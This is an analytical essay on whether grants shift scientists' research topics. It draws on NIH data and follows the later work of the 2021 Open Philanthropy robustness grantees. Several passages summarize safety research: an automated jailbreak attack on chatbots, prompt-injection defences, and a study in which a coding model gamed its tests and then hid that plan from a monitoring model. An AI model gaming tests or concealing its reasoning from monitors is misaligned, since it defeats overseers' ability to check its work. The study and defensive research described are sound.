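*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get a scientist to work on something slightly different. It uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In the NIH's open competitions, scientists propose whatever they like within the agency's broad mission. The NIH also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for a subject it chooses. One of these was for new technologies to study the microbes that live in the human body.

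NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Congress also has some influence on the subjects. It asked for research on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that covered many other pathogens. If scientists had neglected an area because they found it dull or unpromising, part of the money needed to attract them would reflect their dislike of the subject, and a funder with a more appealing subject might pay less.

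To measure how far a call lay from a scientist's past work, Myers compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications, using the algorithm with which the National Library of Medicine finds related articles. The similarity of documents a and b is

Sim(a, b) = Σ_j (w_ja × w_jb)

where the sum runs over all topics j. The weight w_ja is larger when topic j comes up often in document a, and smaller when the topic is common in the literature as a whole. Two papers that both dwell on dengue therefore score higher than two papers that both mention patients.

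Myers then modeled each scientist's decision to apply:

Entry_ij = F(s_ij) + G(p_j) + δn_ij + γX_j + e_ij

Entry_ij is 1 if scientist i applied to call j and 0 otherwise. s_ij is the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work, p_j is the money on offer, n_ij is the number of rivals the scientist expects, X_j is the call's other features, and e_ij is everything else. The model has to include rivals because a generous call attracts more applicants, which lowers everyone's chances, so leaving rivals out would make the money seem less attractive than it is. Nobody recorded how many rivals each scientist expected, so Myers estimated the number by predicting every scientist's probability of applying from the similarity, the money and the call's other features, then adding up the probabilities of all the others.

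The data cover about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, of which only 5.5 in every 10,000 led to an application. In a version of the model based on each scientist's papers from the previous five years, raising similarity by one standard deviation adds 17.5 applications per 10,000 pairs, while raising money by one standard deviation adds 4.1. Other versions differ in which papers they count and whether they allow for rivals. In those that measure both factors in standard deviations, similarity has three to nine times the effect of money.

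A funding call mostly brings in scientists who were already doing very similar work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the publisher's summary of the study, being in the top percentile of similarity to the call's subject matters roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers compares the effects of similarity and money and finds that scientists need, on average, about four times as much NIH funding to make up for a project being one standard deviation less similar to their past work. He illustrates the distance with a laboratory that has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. An outsider might not notice that the laboratory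 had changed direction, yet funding would have to quadruple to make the average project as attractive as the close one. Scientists' reluctance to switch comes partly from the need for new equipment, since a single instrument can easily cost more than $100,000. The rest comes from specialized knowledge and from scientists' preferences about what they work on.

Even so, Myers concludes that the extra cost of targeted calls may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. Applicants to targeted calls and to open competitions had nearly the same record beforehand, with 17.3 and 17.5 papers as first or last author. After the funding decision, the targeted group published 10.3 such papers on average and the open group 9.0. Winning either kind of grant raised the average impact factor of a scientist's journals by about 7%. Some of the benefit comes from who applies, so a funder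 could be pleased with these results without having changed anyone's direction very much.

### Drifting back

Scientists who won the NIH's targeted grants at first published work close to the subject of the call, but their work became less similar to it after a few years, according to a summary of Myers's results in a draft of Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study. ACSH, an American advocacy group that commented on a 2018 draft of Myers's paper, also reported that many researchers returned to their "primary interests" once the award ended. Both accounts rely on the same data, so they count as one piece of evidence. Madsen and Nielsen similarly found that British grant recipients drifted back toward their earlier focus.

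The drift may also be partly due to when people apply. They probably do so when their work happens to be unusually close to a call, and some of them would have moved on to other things whatever the NIH decided. In Myers's summary figures, the average similarity score of papers by all applicants to targeted calls, including those who lost, fell from 83 before the decision to 59 afterwards. The scores vary enormously between applicants, so these averages are only a rough guide. A similar pattern could appear among the robustness grantees if Open Philanthropy approached professors when their interest in safety was at its peak.

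### What professors say they would do with more money

To get money from the NIH's calls, a scientist has to accept the subject. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) instead studied hypothetical grants for any research the recipient liked. They surveyed 4,175 research-active professors at about 150 large American universities, in every major field from engineering to the humanities. Each professor imagined suddenly receiving such a grant, with a randomly assigned value ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

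| Change | Share of professors choosing it |
|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Work faster | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% |

So two thirds of the professors did not put a new direction among their top two uses for free money, and larger grants didn't make that choice more popular. By Myers and Tham's estimates, going from the smallest grant to the largest would lower the share choosing work less related to their current research by about 5 percentage points and raise the share expanding ongoing projects by about 8. The rise is statistically clear, but the fall could be due to chance after correcting for the ten effects that Myers and Tham tested at the same time.

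A grant's length had no detectable effect on whether professors wanted to change direction. Longer grants made them less interested in speed and made those with tenure more willing to take risks. The professors cared much more about money than time, and on average would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year. All the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic amount, 15% to 30%, changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters more for who seeks it (the selection effect) than for what recipients then do (the treatment effect).

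The survey asked about hypothetical money, and only 3.3% of the invited professors completed it. Those who did had similar funding and publications to the rest, but we can't tell from their answers whether a professor who says she would expand her current projects would still do so after a year of talking to a new sponsor. Myers and Tham also discuss an earlier comparison that suggests the opposite: leading biomedical scientists with grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were more likely to change direction than similar scientists funded by the NIH. The Hughes grants were larger, lasted longer and had fewer conditions, so it is hard to tell which of these features mattered, if any did.

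### A penalty for going further afield

Researchers may also hesitate because moving could hurt their careers. The main result of the preprint *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* is a "pivot penalty", meaning that the further scientists venture from their past focus, the less impact their research has. The preprint measures each pivot by counting how often a new paper cites each journal and comparing those counts with the counts for the author's papers from the previous three years. The size of the pivot is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts, so it is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the old ones, and 1 if it cites none of them.

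The penalty could exist even if moving makes nobody's work worse. Some people change direction because their old line of research has stopped producing results, and they might have done badly if they had stayed. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review, praises the data and the breadth of the method but raises other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The evaluator also thinks the preprint explores the benefits of pivoting too little, and questions its choice to compare journals rather than fields.

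That choice would cause trouble in machine learning, where robustness and alignment papers often appear at the same conferences. Suppose 70% of a robustness professor's references are to machine learning conferences and 30% to computer security venues. She then writes her first alignment paper, with 90% of its references to machine learning conferences and 10% to philosophy journals. Her pivot score is only 0.09, even though she has made the move an alignment funder would want. The move might have been easy for her, because the same reviewers and colleagues would read the new paper. But we can't tell that from the score, which would be just as low for someone who had to learn a whole new set of methods from papers at those conferences.

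### Colleagues, accidents and the Rockefeller Foundation

Scientists often change direction for reasons that have little to do with the size of a grant. In *Why researchers change direction*, RoRI's Josie Coburn describes interviews with 21 biomedical researchers about projects that had changed between the award of a grant and the resulting publications. She reports that such changes were common. Almost all the interviewees mentioned lucky accidents, and several said the luck had begun with a failure. One described collaborations as "where a lot of the magic happens". Institutions sometimes forced a change, as when malaria researchers had to switch to COVID.

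The interviewees also thought the funder's attitude mattered. One compared some funders to trains, which can only reach a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Many of those who had changed direction said their funding had given them the protected space to do so. Coburn infers that funders who want to set the direction of research will probably have to do more than offer money for a particular problem, for example by supporting collaboration and tolerating failure. With only 21 interviews, she can't say how common each cause is. People may also remember a happy accident more readily than a gradual adjustment to what funders were paying for.

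Open Philanthropy gave its grantees considerable freedom, so a professor could keep the same research topic as easily as change it. Its small grant for the 2021 ICLR workshop may therefore have been better suited to changing people's interests than its size suggests, because the workshop introduced robustness researchers to people with other concerns. Mancuso and Broström cite a study of a French program that provides a little evidence for this. Scientists funded through calls on set themes broadened their circle of co-authors more than those funded through open calls did.

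Historians can disagree about whether money changed a field, even with decades of hindsight and a foundation's archives. In the 1930s Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division, directed its grants toward biologists who used the tools of physics and chemistry. In 1938 he called the subject "molecular biology". The historian Robert Kohler portrayed Weaver as an active manager of science whose program did much to build the new field. Pnina Abir-Am, another historian, argued in the early 1980s that such accounts gave the foundation too much credit. She thought it mainly helped bring the techniques of physics into biology and passed over some of the more original proposals.

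It is hard to tell whether a foundation caused a change or was good at spotting one already under way, partly because the records look much the same. Both show grants to the right people shorty before their best work. Weaver's new name makes this harder still, because it made a scattered set of existing projects look like a single field with a single sponsor. The term "AI safety" could have the same effect on robustness research, and later historians could easily credit Open Philanthropy with papers that it only helped to label.

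### What carries over to robustness researchers

The NIH used targeted calls to draw scientists to a subject, whereas the robustness grants of 2021 paid robustness researchers for robustness research. In Myers's terms, the grants were about as similar to the researchers' past work as they could be. His results suggest that such researchers would readily accept the money, but give no reason to expect them to change topic. Any move toward alignment had to come from something else, such as new colleagues, new students or a growing interest in the funder's reasons.

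The sums were also much smaller than in medicine. The NIH grants in one of Myers's comparisons averaged about $1.9 million over their lifetime, including overheads, while a typical robustness grant was $330,000. Taken literally, his fourfold price would turn $330,000 into $1.32 million, and only Madry, among the twelve grantees of 2021, received that much. But $330,000 was a normal grant for American universities as a whole, where Myers and Tham put the median at $300,000 over three years. For most professors, then, Open Philanthropy's offer was one ordinary grant among several, and they could usually find another sponsor if they disliked Open Philanthropy's interests.

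Switching was probably easier too, because a robustness researcher can take up alignment without buying new instruments or learning to work with lab animals. Someone who knows how to search for the worst possible input to an image classifier can adapt the method to a chatbot, and will already know how to train a neural network and analyze its errors. But studying large language models takes computing power that a university group may not be able to afford, and a professor who can experiment only on small models might reasonably stay with image classifiers.

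Machine learning researchers also publish faster than biologists, often turning an idea into a conference paper within a year. Trying a new subject may set them back by one paper, whereas a biologist might have to risk several years. This makes it easier for them to take up alignment, and also to drop it, so an evaluator should expect robustness researchers' topic shares to vary more from year to year than those of the NIH's scientists, and shouldn't take a single alignment paper as a sign of lasting change.

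AI companies complicate the comparison further. The professors in Myers and Tham's survey earned about $157,000 a year on average, and companies can offer sought-after machine learning researchers far more, which a grant that pays for one student can't match. Myers's model also assumes that, after adjusting for lasting differences between scientists and yearly changes that affect everyone, the alternatives to a targeted call are equally attractive from one call to the next. In machine learning, the alternatives changed quickly and unequally as companies competed for people with particular skills. Those jobs could draw a researcher away from alignment or pay her to work on it full time, and in either case the grant might have had little effect on her decision.

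The American Economic Association notes that changing scientists' research is expensive once their careers have begun. A second-year doctoral student, by contrast, has few papers, no laboratory to re-equip and no grants that depend on a reputation in robustness. If the NIH evidence is a guide, $110,000 a year would do more to influence a student's first choice of subject than to persuade a professor to change subjects.

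## What have the funded professors and postdocs worked on since?

Most of the people who received robustness grants in 2021 have since done at least some work on language models, as has much of their field. A few have published on alignment in the narrow sense, while others study how to stop outsiders from misusing or hijacking chatbots. One now works mostly on training data. Four have held positions at OpenAI, but only two in roles that were clearly about safety.

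The researchers' best-known papers show which subjects they took up, but not what share of their work each subject makes up. Measuring that would take complete publication lists and the hand coding described earlier.

The grantees were also closely connected. Schmidt, Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, a third of the 2021 list, wrote *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* with Kunal Talwar in 2018, three years before the grants. Santurkar and Tsipras were Madry's doctoral students. Both then became postdocs at Stanford, where one of their hosts was Percy Liang, who had supervised Jia's and Raghunathan's doctorates. A subject that became popular in Madry's or Liang's group could therefore appear in several grantees' work regardless of the grants.

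### Aleksander Madry: from image classifiers to OpenAI

Between 2017 and 2020, Madry's laboratory at MIT was one of the main centers of research on adversarial examples. Its best-known experiment of those years appeared in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). The researchers altered each training picture imperceptibly until a network classified it as something else, then gave it that incorrect label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labeled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabeled, but a new network trained on it recognized cats in unaltered pictures far more often than chance.

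The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that people can't see but that help tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Like the mushroom app that detected tables, the network had learned a stand-in for what its developers wanted. But the experiments were still about altered pictures with an agreed correct label, so a coder would class them as robustness research.

The three-year grant that Open Philanthropy made for Madry's research dates from February 2021. Over the next two years his group published a good deal on training data. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park, Engstrom and colleagues tried to predict how a network would treat a particular picture from the list of pictures in its training set. Their approximation is simple:

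f(S) ≈ b + Σ w_i, summed over every training picture i in S

Here S is the chosen set of training pictures, f(S) is the network's score for the correct answer on the test picture, and b is a constant. The weight w_i measures how much training picture i raises or lowers the score. To estimate the weights, the researchers trained many networks on different random subsets and compared the results. A developer could use the method to find which examples caused the mushroom app's mistakes, but it is a general tool for understanding models rather than robustness or alignment research.

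In 2023, while the grant was still running, Madry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team to evaluate models for "catastrophic risks" before their release, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*. His biography, quoted in NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, described the team's job as "tracking, evaluating, forecasting, and helping protect against" such risks. This was plainly a safety role that a funder worried about advanced AI would have welcomed, but it was not quite alignment research. A team can learn how dangerous a model might be, for example by discovering that it could help with a serious cyberattack, without learning whether the model does what its developers intend.

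In July 2024, after less than a year, OpenAI removed Madry from the job and assigned him to work on AI reasoning, according to NBC Connecticut and, later, Fortune (2025). ThePrint relayed a more flattering account, that he had moved to a "bigger role within the research organization". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a very important new research project and said that two other executives would take over the team, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which makes them better at hard problems, so judging by job description alone, Madry had left safety for research on making AI more capable.

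Yet the paper Madry co-wrote that is most clearly about alignment came after the move. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, studied a model that was learning to write software. The model sometimes passed the automatic tests without writing the program that the tests were meant to check. A second, weaker model could often catch this by reading the first model's written reasoning, which openly stated the plan to cheat. The researchers then penalized the first model for such plans during training. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped stating the plan in its reasoning.

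Nobody had altered the inputs, and the model had learned to pursue something other than what its developers wanted, so this counts as alignment research even under a narrow definition. A study that relied on job titles would have counted Madry as a success in early 2024 and a failure in 2025, although the papers suggest nearly the reverse.

His later moves are also hard to classify. He resigned in May 2026, and AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI* reported that he planned a venture on the economic implications of AI. By October he had returned, and La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that he would work with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another author of the monitoring paper. The headline linked his return to growing concern about the progress of AI, but working with the chief scientist could involve safety, capabilities or both.

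*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team he founded. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

### Zico Kolter: from guarantees to language-model security

Kolter took a more direct path. Before his grant, he was known for defenses with a mathematical guarantee. Most defenses of that period failed soon after they appeared, when somebody published a stronger attack. A guarantee means that no later attack can break the defense using the kind of alteration it covers.

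Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave one of the most widely used guarantees in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and goes with the most common answer. If the top answer wins at least a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets at most p_B, no alteration smaller than R can change the result, where

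R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The strength of the noise is s, its standard deviation, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the bell curve. With s = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread a change of 0.64 evenly over a typical picture of about 150,000 color values could shift each by less than half of one step on the usual 256-step scale. The guarantee is real but small. (It also has a tiny chance of being wrong, since the system can only estimate the shares from a finite number of noisy copies.)

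Guarantees of this kind need a measure of how far an input has changed, and language doesn't offer a good one. Adding the word "not" can change a request's meaning more than adding a paragraph of padding. Kolter's best-known work on language models is therefore about attacks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang, Carlini, Kolter and colleagues, showed that a computer could find text that made chatbots comply with requests they normally refuse. Text found by experimenting on freely available models often worked on commercial ones too. Kolter concluded that such chatbots "are attack vectors", aรemark his Carnegie Mellon University profile links to.

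This paper falls within the three-year grant, which began in May 2021. It counts as both robustness and alignment under the coding rule. "Aligned" in its title refers to models whose developers had trained them to refuse some requests.

Kolter also has papers that would pass a narrower test. He co-authored *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which looked for patterns inside a language model that are associated with honesty, then strengthened or weakened them to change how honestly the model answered. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal, Sam and colleagues, 2025), which came out after the grant ended, tried to build safe behavior into a model from the start by filtering and rewriting the text it learns from. Developers more often add such behavior at the end of training, which may make it easier to undo.

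Andy Zou, first author on the 2023 papers, was a doctoral student who had already helped found the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Zou may have influenced the professor's choice of subject at least as much as the grant did.

Kolter was head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department by early 2025, when he got money from another safety program, this one set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The money was for studying why an attack on one model so often works on others, according to the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. This is the most puzzling result of the 2023 attack paper, so he was continuing work he had begun during the Open Philanthropy grant.

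Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and soon became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which reviews the company's safety assessments and can delay the release of a model. When OpenAI reorganized its business in October 2025, he remained chair, with the right to observe meetings of the for-profit company's board. Madry, also a 2021 grantee, started a team at OpenAI to produce the kind of assessments that the committee reviews.

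The share of papers on each topic would not reflect any of this, since a board member can delay a dangerous model without publishing anything. But it would be rash to credit the grant for Kolter's appointment to the board. OpenAI had good reasons to want someone who was both the head of a leading machine learning department and an expert on breaking chatbots, and Kolter would probably have become both without $110,000 a year from Open Philanthropy.

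### Ludwig Schmidt: from robustness to training data

Schmidt also started with adversarial robustness, and co-wrote with Madry and Tsipras the 2017 paper that made adversarial training a standard defense. He then became interested in failures that occur without an attacker. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test pictures for ImageNet, the field's most popular benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could so that the new pictures would be like the old ones. Existing models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures.

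Open Philanthropy funded Schmidt's work on adversarial robustness at the University of Washington from October 2021. By then, OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, had proved far more robust to unfamiliar pictures than earlier models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), by Fang, Ilharco, Wortsman, Schmidt and colleagues, tested the possible reasons one at a time: the number of pictures, their variety, the use of captions in training or in testing, and the way CLIP learns by comparing pictures with captions. It found that the variety of the training data accounted for most of the gain.

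This result gives researchers good reason to stop designing defenses and start studying data, and Schmidt did so on a large scale. He helped to assemble LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion pictures with captions. He was then a senior author of *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco, Fang and colleagues, 2023), which set up a contest where participants choose training data from a pool of 12.8 billion picture-caption pairs while the training procedure stays fixed. A model trained on the paper's best selection beat OpenAI's comparable CLIP model by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet with the same amount of computing. A 2024 sequel set up the same kind of contest for language models' training text. Schmidt has since moved to Stanford.

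His work is useful and widely used, and it followed sensibly from a robustness question, but it took him further from alignment. He found that the training data that makes a model more reliable on unfamiliar inputs also makes it better at nearly everything else, and he then helped everyone get more of that data. Someone worried about how fast AI was advancing might reasonably have mixed feelings about a grantee doing this.

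A defender of the grant could reply that open datasets let university researchers study models instead of having to trust what companies say about them. That seems right, and it benefits safety research as a whole. But the coding rule would classify the papers on data selection as "neither".

### Two postdocs who went to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy intended its support for Tsipras's early career at Stanford to last three years. His most influential paper from that time is *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras, Liang and Valiant, 2022). It examines how a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt without further training. The researchers trained small models of the same design on strings of numbers, each generated by a simple formula that the model never saw. Given a string from a new formula, the model predicted the next value about as well as the best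 standard statistical method. The experiment provides a good deal of evidence about how such models learn, but little about their goals.

Santurkar came closer to alignment. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus, Ladhak and colleagues, compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers were often far from the public's, and asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group only partly helped. The study counts as alignment research if the developers wanted a chatbot that represents its users fairly, because it tests for that, but is closer to political science if they never thought about it.

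Both later joined OpenAI. The long author lists on company papers rarely show who worked on which part, so much less is publicly known about what the two studied after the move than before it.

### Images, text and security

In the same years, Hein and Brendel, both in Tübingen, worked on the problem that many robustness defenses didn't work. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested more than 50 published models with a standard set of attacks. All but one were less robust than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

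Brendel's research before the grant included *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), about a system for reading handwritten digits. As should happen with a robust system, the alterations that fooled it mostly pushed a digit toward the point where a person might also be unsure which of two digits it was.

During his grant, Brendel helped develop a check on robustness evaluations, described in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). The researchers modified a defended network so that it was certain to have an adversarial example. If an evaluator's attack can't find one, the attack is too weak for its failure on the original network to be evidence that the network is robust. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed this check. The same approach would be useful in alignment, where a test may find no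 bad behavior only because it is a poor test, but the paper is about robustness.

Both men have since broadened their work without changing its character much. Hein has moved on to models that answer questions about pictures. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh, Croce and Hein retrained the part of such a model that processes the picture, so that a doctored image would be less likely to produce a false answer. They also tested whether images could make the model produce text its developers had tried to prevent, so a small part of the paper overlaps with alignment. Brendel, who went on to lead a group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has worked on generalization and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had people judge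 what individual parts of nine image models respond to, and found that larger and newer models were no easier to understand than older ones.

Jia has always worked on text. With Liang, he showed in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) that adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage could cut the average score of 16 question-answering systems from 75% to 36%. Good Ventures lists his August 2021 grant as support for early-career research, and he spent those years building a laboratory at the University of Southern California. Its papers have dealt with how language models learn from examples in a prompt, where they store memorized text, and how an author could prove that a company trained a model on her work. These aren't alignment questions, though a robustness researcher is well prepared to study them.

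Wagner was a computer security expert long before he took up machine learning. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, defeated six of nine recent defenses completely and a seventh in part. Since then he has turned to prompt injection, in which an AI assistant follows instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or email. Chen, Zharmagambetov, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2024), including Wagner, trained language models to follow the user's instructions instead of hidden ones. The researchers first called their paper *Aligning LLMs to Be Robust Against Prompt Injection* and later renamed it *SecAlign: Defending Against Prompt Injection with Preference Optimization*. A title search for "aligning" would find only the first version, although both address the same problem. Coders would class both as overlap, because an outsider has altered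 the input and the model has to determine whose instructions to follow.

Working on prompt injection is hardly a change of direction for a security researcher. Attackers have slipped commands into data for decades, and Wagner could have taken up the problem without hearing about the risks of advanced AI.

### Follow-on grants

Besides Raghunathan, at least two of the 2021 grantees received more money from Open Philanthropy, and their new grants had quite different purposes. Xie received $114,000 in January 2023 for more work on adversarial robustness, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. Open Philanthropy said the money would pay for two graduate students to work on the subject. Xie's first grant still had a year to run at the time.

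Xie's research had already started to broaden. Before 2021 he worked on image classifiers and showed, surprisingly, that adversarial examples, used carefully in training, could make a classifier more accurate on ordinary pictures. Later his group used a language model to write better captions for 1.3 billion images from fellow grantee Schmidt's DataComp collection. This is mainstream research on training data.

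The group has also published on the safety of language models. In *STAR-1: Safer Alignment of Reasoning LLMs with 1K Data* (2025), Wang, Tu, Wang and colleagues, including Xie, selected 1,000 examples that teach a reasoning model to think about a safety policy before it answers. Models trained on them did about 40% better on average across four safety benchmarks and only about 1% worse on reasoning tasks. Under the coding rule, this looks like alignment work, because the method teaches a model what its developers intend and the harmful requests need no special wording. Many people in the alignment community would object that refusing a dangerous request is misuse prevention, and that we learn little from it about a capable system with its own goals.

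Song's follow-on grant is by far the larger. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $3,390,000 over three years from June 2025, about ten times what Open Philanthropy gave her in 2021. The project, which suits her background in computer security, will measure how well language models can carry out every stage of a cyberattack. She won the grant through a call for proposals on testing what models can do. It also suggests that Open Philanthropy's interests had moved, since it funded her in 2021 to make models harder to fool and in 2025 to find out how dangerous they could be.

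Like Madry's work on Preparedness, the new project is safety research concerned with a model's abilities rather than its aims. Song had shown some interest in alignment before either grant. She co-authored *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns, Basart and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether language models could predict people's moral judgments about everyday situations. In 2023 she and Kolter were co-authors on *Representation Engineering*. She runs a large group and publishes a lot, so two papers are weak evidence of a trend.

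The new grant also makes it harder to tell what she would work on without the funder's support. Her first grant ended in early 2024 and the next began in June 2025, leaving a gap of only about 16 months. Papers from most of that gap would come from work begun during the first grant.

### The 2015 grantees after ten years

The robustness grants of 2021 ended too recently to show much about lasting change. The Future of Life Institute's first grants started in September 2015 and ran for up to three years, so their recipients have had at least eight years to continue the funded work, return to their earlier research or move to something else. The institute says one criterion for choosing projects was "the part a grant may play in career development", so it's fair to look at what recipients did afterward.

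Dietterich was already eminent, and his subject hardly changed. He gave his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in February 2016 on "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence", and gave versions of the talk in Shenzhen and Nanjing that May. In June he helped to organize a workshop on reliable machine learning with Liang, Steinhardt and two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit devoted to alignment. According to an account that the institute published, "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions". The workshop took place five years before Open Philanthropy paid for the similar gathering at ICLR.

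*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced one of the standard tests of robustness without an attacker. The test adds 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and digital noise, to ordinary pictures at five levels of severity. Dietterich has stayed in robustness and continued to work on the problem he proposed to study in 2015, how a system can recognize an input unlike anything it has seen. His co-author Dan Hendrycks went on to lead the Center for AI Safety.

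Liang's 2015 project aimed to develop models that work under any conditions within a "safe" range, models that learn the real reason for an answer instead of a shortcut, and a way for a system to detect when its assumptions no longer hold. An early result, *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016), described a system for interpreting sentences that considers every rule consistent with its training examples. It answers only if all the rules agree, and otherwise returns "don't know".

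Since then he has become one of the most influential academics working on language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models for accuracy, robustness, bias and several other qualities under the same conditions. He also co-wrote *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li, Taori and colleagues, 2023), which made it cheaper to study how models learn from people's preferences. AlpacaFarm is alignment research in the ordinary sense, but little of the credit for it can go to the 2015 award, because Open Philanthropy had by then given him a much larger grant specifically for alignment.

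Ermon's record is the strangest. His early papers under the grant were about counting. Suppose a system has to estimate how many of billions of possible traffic situations would end in a crash. It can't check them all, but it can keep only the situations that satisfy a random yes-or-no condition, which about half of them do, then apply another condition, and continue until no crashes remain. If that takes ten conditions, there were around 2¹⁰, or a thousand, crashes at the start. With the right kind of condition, a mathematician can prove how accurate the estimate is. Ermon and his students tried to find simpler conditions that were faster to check and still allowed such a proof.

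Eight years after the grant, he was one of the authors of *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which became one of the most widely used methods in alignment. Developers who want to train a chatbot on people's preferences usually had to train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the chatbot to please it. The paper showed how to skip the second model. Given a reply A that people preferred to a reply B, the developer adjusts the chatbot to make this quantity as small as possible:

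−log σ( β [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

π(A) is the probability that the chatbot now gives reply A, and π₀(A) is the probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the chatbot may move from where it started. The quantity shrinks as A becomes more likely and B less likely, relative to the starting point. If people prefer flattery, the method will teach flattery, but its purpose is to convey what people want. Wagner's group used it to train models to ignore hidden instructions.

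By 2018, Ermon's grant had produced solid work on probability but nothing on alignment. By 2023, he had co-written one of the central papers on alignment. Tracing that paper back to a grant for certified reasoning would be far-fetched. In between, he had spent years on image generation, and language models had become good enough for the problem it addressed to matter to thousands of developers.

### Coding the records

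The table applies the rule described earlier to the papers discussed here. A person counts under the narrow definition if at least one paper since the grant began is mainly about alignment. The broad definition also includes papers coded "both", such as those on making chatbots resist misuse. "Persistence" means such work continued after the original grant's term. The table leaves out Raghunathan, whom Open Philanthropy first supported as a doctoral student. Madry's post is given as of October 2026. The other posts are given as of 2025 or earlier and may have changed.

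| Person | Topic before the grant | Main topics since | Latest known post and any safety role | Persistence | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | | | | | | |
| Madry | Robustness | Training data, monitoring of reasoning models | OpenAI; led Preparedness, 2023–24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kolter | Robustness | Misuse of language models, safety training | Carnegie Mellon; safety oversight on OpenAI's board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
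| Song | Security, robustness, some alignment | Language-model safety, cyberattack abilities | UC Berkeley | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, as before the grant |
| Wagner | Robustness, security | Prompt injection | UC Berkeley | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xie | Robustness | Image data, refusal of harmful requests | UC Santa Cruz | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Santurkar | Robustness | Opinions of language models | OpenAI | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
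| Hein | Robustness | Robustness of image and question-answering models | Tübingen | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Brendel | Robustness | Evaluation, interpretability, generalization | Max Planck Institute | No | No | No |
| Jia | Robustness | Memorization and learning in language models | Southern California | No | No | No |
| Schmidt | Robustness, generalization | Training data | Stanford | No | No | No |
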